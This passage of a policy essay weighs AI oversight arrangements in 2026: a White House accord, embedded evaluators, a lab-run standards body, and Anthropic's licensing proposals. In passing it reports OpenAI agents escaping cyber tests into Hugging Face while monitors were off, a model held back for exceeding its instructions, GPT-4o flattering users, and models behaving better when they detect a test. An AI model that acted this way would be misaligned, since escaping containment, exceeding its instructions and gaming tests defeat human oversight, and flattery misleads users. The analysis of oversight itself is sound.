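The company still chooses its level of acceptable risk and can leave the final decision to its chief executive. It must send the Commission a report by the time the model goes on sale, so officials might not start studying the evidence until customers have the model. As with platforms under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can undo a launch but does not approve it beforehand. An order to undo a launch would come too late for a model that people can download.

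### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that officials and the companies later agreed on.

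- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

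Meta's privacy order from the FTC has a similar structure, but the FTC must approve Meta's assessor, whereas companies under the accord hire their own auditors. *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) notes that the accord creates no public authority that can compel access to the companies or penalise them. If an auditor objects to a release, the board committee can take up the objection, but the agreed deadlines don't require the company to wait for the committee.

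The accord may still improve internal audit, which most labs neglected. Internal auditors work for the company but normally report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve companies 0% for involving them. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

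An audit's value depends on what the auditors can see. OpenAI's automated monitors were not running on the cyber tests from which its agents escaped in July. Auditors would have missed this if they had read only the company's policies, but they might have found it quickly by comparing its list of experiments with its monitoring logs. Wider access also makes it easier to leak or steal the company's secrets, so a lab has a fair reason to limit it.

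A newer pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, covers more countries. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

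### Evaluators inside the labs

In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Under Amodei's plan, as described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, evaluators would have access to the offices, internal systems and risk assessments, and would study how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

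Such access could solve a problem that OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they learned about safety approvals mainly from Sam Altman. An evaluator who can read test results and question engineers can find out whether a review took place. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, according to KTVU.

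Mowshowitz thinks the labs are doing some good by letting evaluators in but have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. OpenAI, for example, limits which employees one group of assessors may talk to freely.

Evaluators cannot stop a launch. They can advise the company and tell the public what they found, but a company that hosts them voluntarily can presumably ask them to leave. Amodei therefore wants a law requiring every frontier company to accept them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he cites bank supervision as the model. Bank supervisors answer to a public authority, so a bank cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

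### A standards body run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want common safety standards, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hoped to launch the body without that oversight by early 2027.

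李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

The new authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, decide how labs should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some planners doubted CAISI had enough resources.

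The labs' model for the AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Most brokers must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Without a law behind it, the AI body would have to rely on its members' agreement, and a lab that disliked a ruling could probably leave and accept some bad publicity. Common standards could still help a safety reviewer inside a lab. If a product manager called a test excessive, the reviewer could point out that rivals also accept it.

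### Proposals for a power to block

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted an agency like the FAA to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic turned the idea into a detailed proposal in its accompanying Advanced AI Framework, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes.

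Anthropic later gave members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Amodei set out a broader plan in November. The table compares the three, using the summary of the bill in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | June essay and framework | Draft bill | November essay |
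|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency or private evaluators that it authorises | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government agencies, licensed private organisations, or both |
| What the government could block | A release, including one that has already happened | A model's release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| When it could act | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three listed causes | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold crossed without adequate safeguards |
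| Who decides | The government, with protections against favouritism | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A qualified agency, under a defined procedure |

The draft bill is by far the narrowest. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too prone to exceed its instructions. To block that release under the bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that a disaster was foreseeable and near. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and audits, but Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the bill may contain what Anthropic thought Congress would accept.

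The proposal in the November essay would let the government step in before a launch date is set. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that a "well-defined administrative process" should prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic's own rule sets a 14-day wait.

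OpenAI published a similar argument a few hours later. In *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, Deutscher (2026) quotes Altman and Greg Brockman as writing that progress past each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The quoted passage does not specify whether a lab would have to convince the government or only itself.

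Some critics think these plans are too weak. Mowshowitz doubts that compulsory risk reports and audits would be effective, since a company could comply without taking the exercise seriously. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and promise to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

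### Does the comparison with aircraft and drugs hold?

An aircraft manufacturer and the FAA agree on the safety rules before testing begins, but AI researchers have not yet agreed on safety rules for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form, and notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems. A powerful model may also detect a test and behave better than usual. A regulator relying on poor tests could refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

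However, a lab that decides alone has the same poor tests and a financial reason to read them optimistically. A regulator can ask for a safety case, in which the company draws on several kinds of evidence, so no single test has to settle the matter. The company must then show that the model is safe, as the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA. But regulators need to understand the model well enough to see what the safety case leaves out.

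Models are also harder to define than aircraft. An airliner's approved design stays the same until the manufacturer gets a change approved. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly after its release, and customers connect models to tools the developer has never seen. Requiring approval for every update would delay improvements, but an update that looks harmless can do damage, as when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users.

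Drug regulators deal with this by approving a medicine for stated uses and requiring a new application for important changes. A model's licence could similarly cover stated kinds of access. The lab would apply again before letting the model control a computer unsupervised, for example, or when the model's scores on dangerous abilities rose by a set amount. If the lab decided which changes were important, it would have the same freedom as Meta's product teams, which fill in their own risk questionnaires.

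AI models can also do harm before anyone launches them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a licence that covered only releases would not have prevented it. Regulators in the older industries also control earlier stages. A nuclear company needs permission before it loads fuel into a reactor. A drug company must send its plans to the FDA at least 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people, and the FDA can stop the trial.

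Amodei's November plan is closer to these rules than to aircraft certification, because labs would have to assess the risks before training or internal use. Officials would have to know that a training run was happening. The largest runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but a lab can retrain an existing model with far less equipment.

### Speed and expertise

New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, according to Amodei. Labs release models every few months, so even a one-year review could keep a model off the market until it was obsolete. Regulators could save time by studying a model while the lab is still training it. They could also work to a deadline, as the FDA does with plans for drug trials, but an overworked agency might then run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

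A delay that applies to every lab also sets each one back less than a voluntary delay. If a lab three months ahead of its nearest rival waited two months alone, its lead would shrink to one month, but it would stay at three if the law made both wait. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause partly because careful labs would fall behind careless ones, and a licence would largely remove that problem among American companies.

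A mandatory review before launch would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, according to Freedom Bunker. A three-month review would use up half of a six-month lead. He would protect the lead with stricter controls on chip exports, a ban on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better security against theft. Hot Air replies that China has other ways to get computing power and that its labs release new models nearly every month. A short review of the few most dangerous models is therefore easier to defend than a long review of every model.

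Governments would also need people who understand frontier models, and labs can pay them far more. The American nuclear regulator is losing its most experienced staff, and CAISI may already be too small. Amodei proposes letting private evaluators do the testing under government inspection. The FAA used a similar arrangement at Boeing, where the engineers knew the aircraft well but depended on Boeing for their careers. Private evaluators who rely on labs for their fees would also have a reason to please them. The government could reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluator for each model and paying it from a levy on the labs.

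A levy would not make the field larger. Hot Air complains that the available evaluators have close ties to Anthropic and its backers. The piece also makes much wilder claims, but conflicts of interest are likely in a small field. For example, 李 reports that the planners of the standards body considered Paul Christiano as a scientific adviser, although he already sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and advises CAISI.

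### Political misuse and protection for incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. Unchecked officials are a real danger, but the government can already stop a model without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both, according to Masnick on the blog Techdirt. A licensing law could at least require published standards, set time limits and provide a right of appeal.

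Le Pogam also argues that regulating labs that can afford armies of lawyers would let them write the rules and shut others out. A critic quoted by Hot Air makes the same argument about the draft legislation that Anthropic circulated, which reportedly defines a frontier model as one that took 10²⁵ calculations to train. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷, so a company using 1% of a leading lab's computing power would meet the definition.

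Under Anthropic's June framework, though, a developer must not only meet the computing power test but also have AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget of over $1 billion. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a small research budget would be exempt. It is unclear whether the draft bill keeps this condition. If it doesn't, the critics would have a much stronger case.

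The exemption could let a small company release a dangerous model without review. A licence would still favour the largest of the companies it covered. If a review cost $20 million, it would take 4% of the yearly revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.05% for one earning $40 billion. Regulators could correct this by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

Anthropic would benefit if the law forced its rivals to accept delays it has already chosen. That is a good reason to check the details of its proposals, but not evidence that the models are safe. The planned standards body is more open to the charge of protecting incumbents, because three leading labs would design the rules without government oversight. According to 李, some people in the industry already fear that the body would make it harder for developers of open models to compete or help set the standards.
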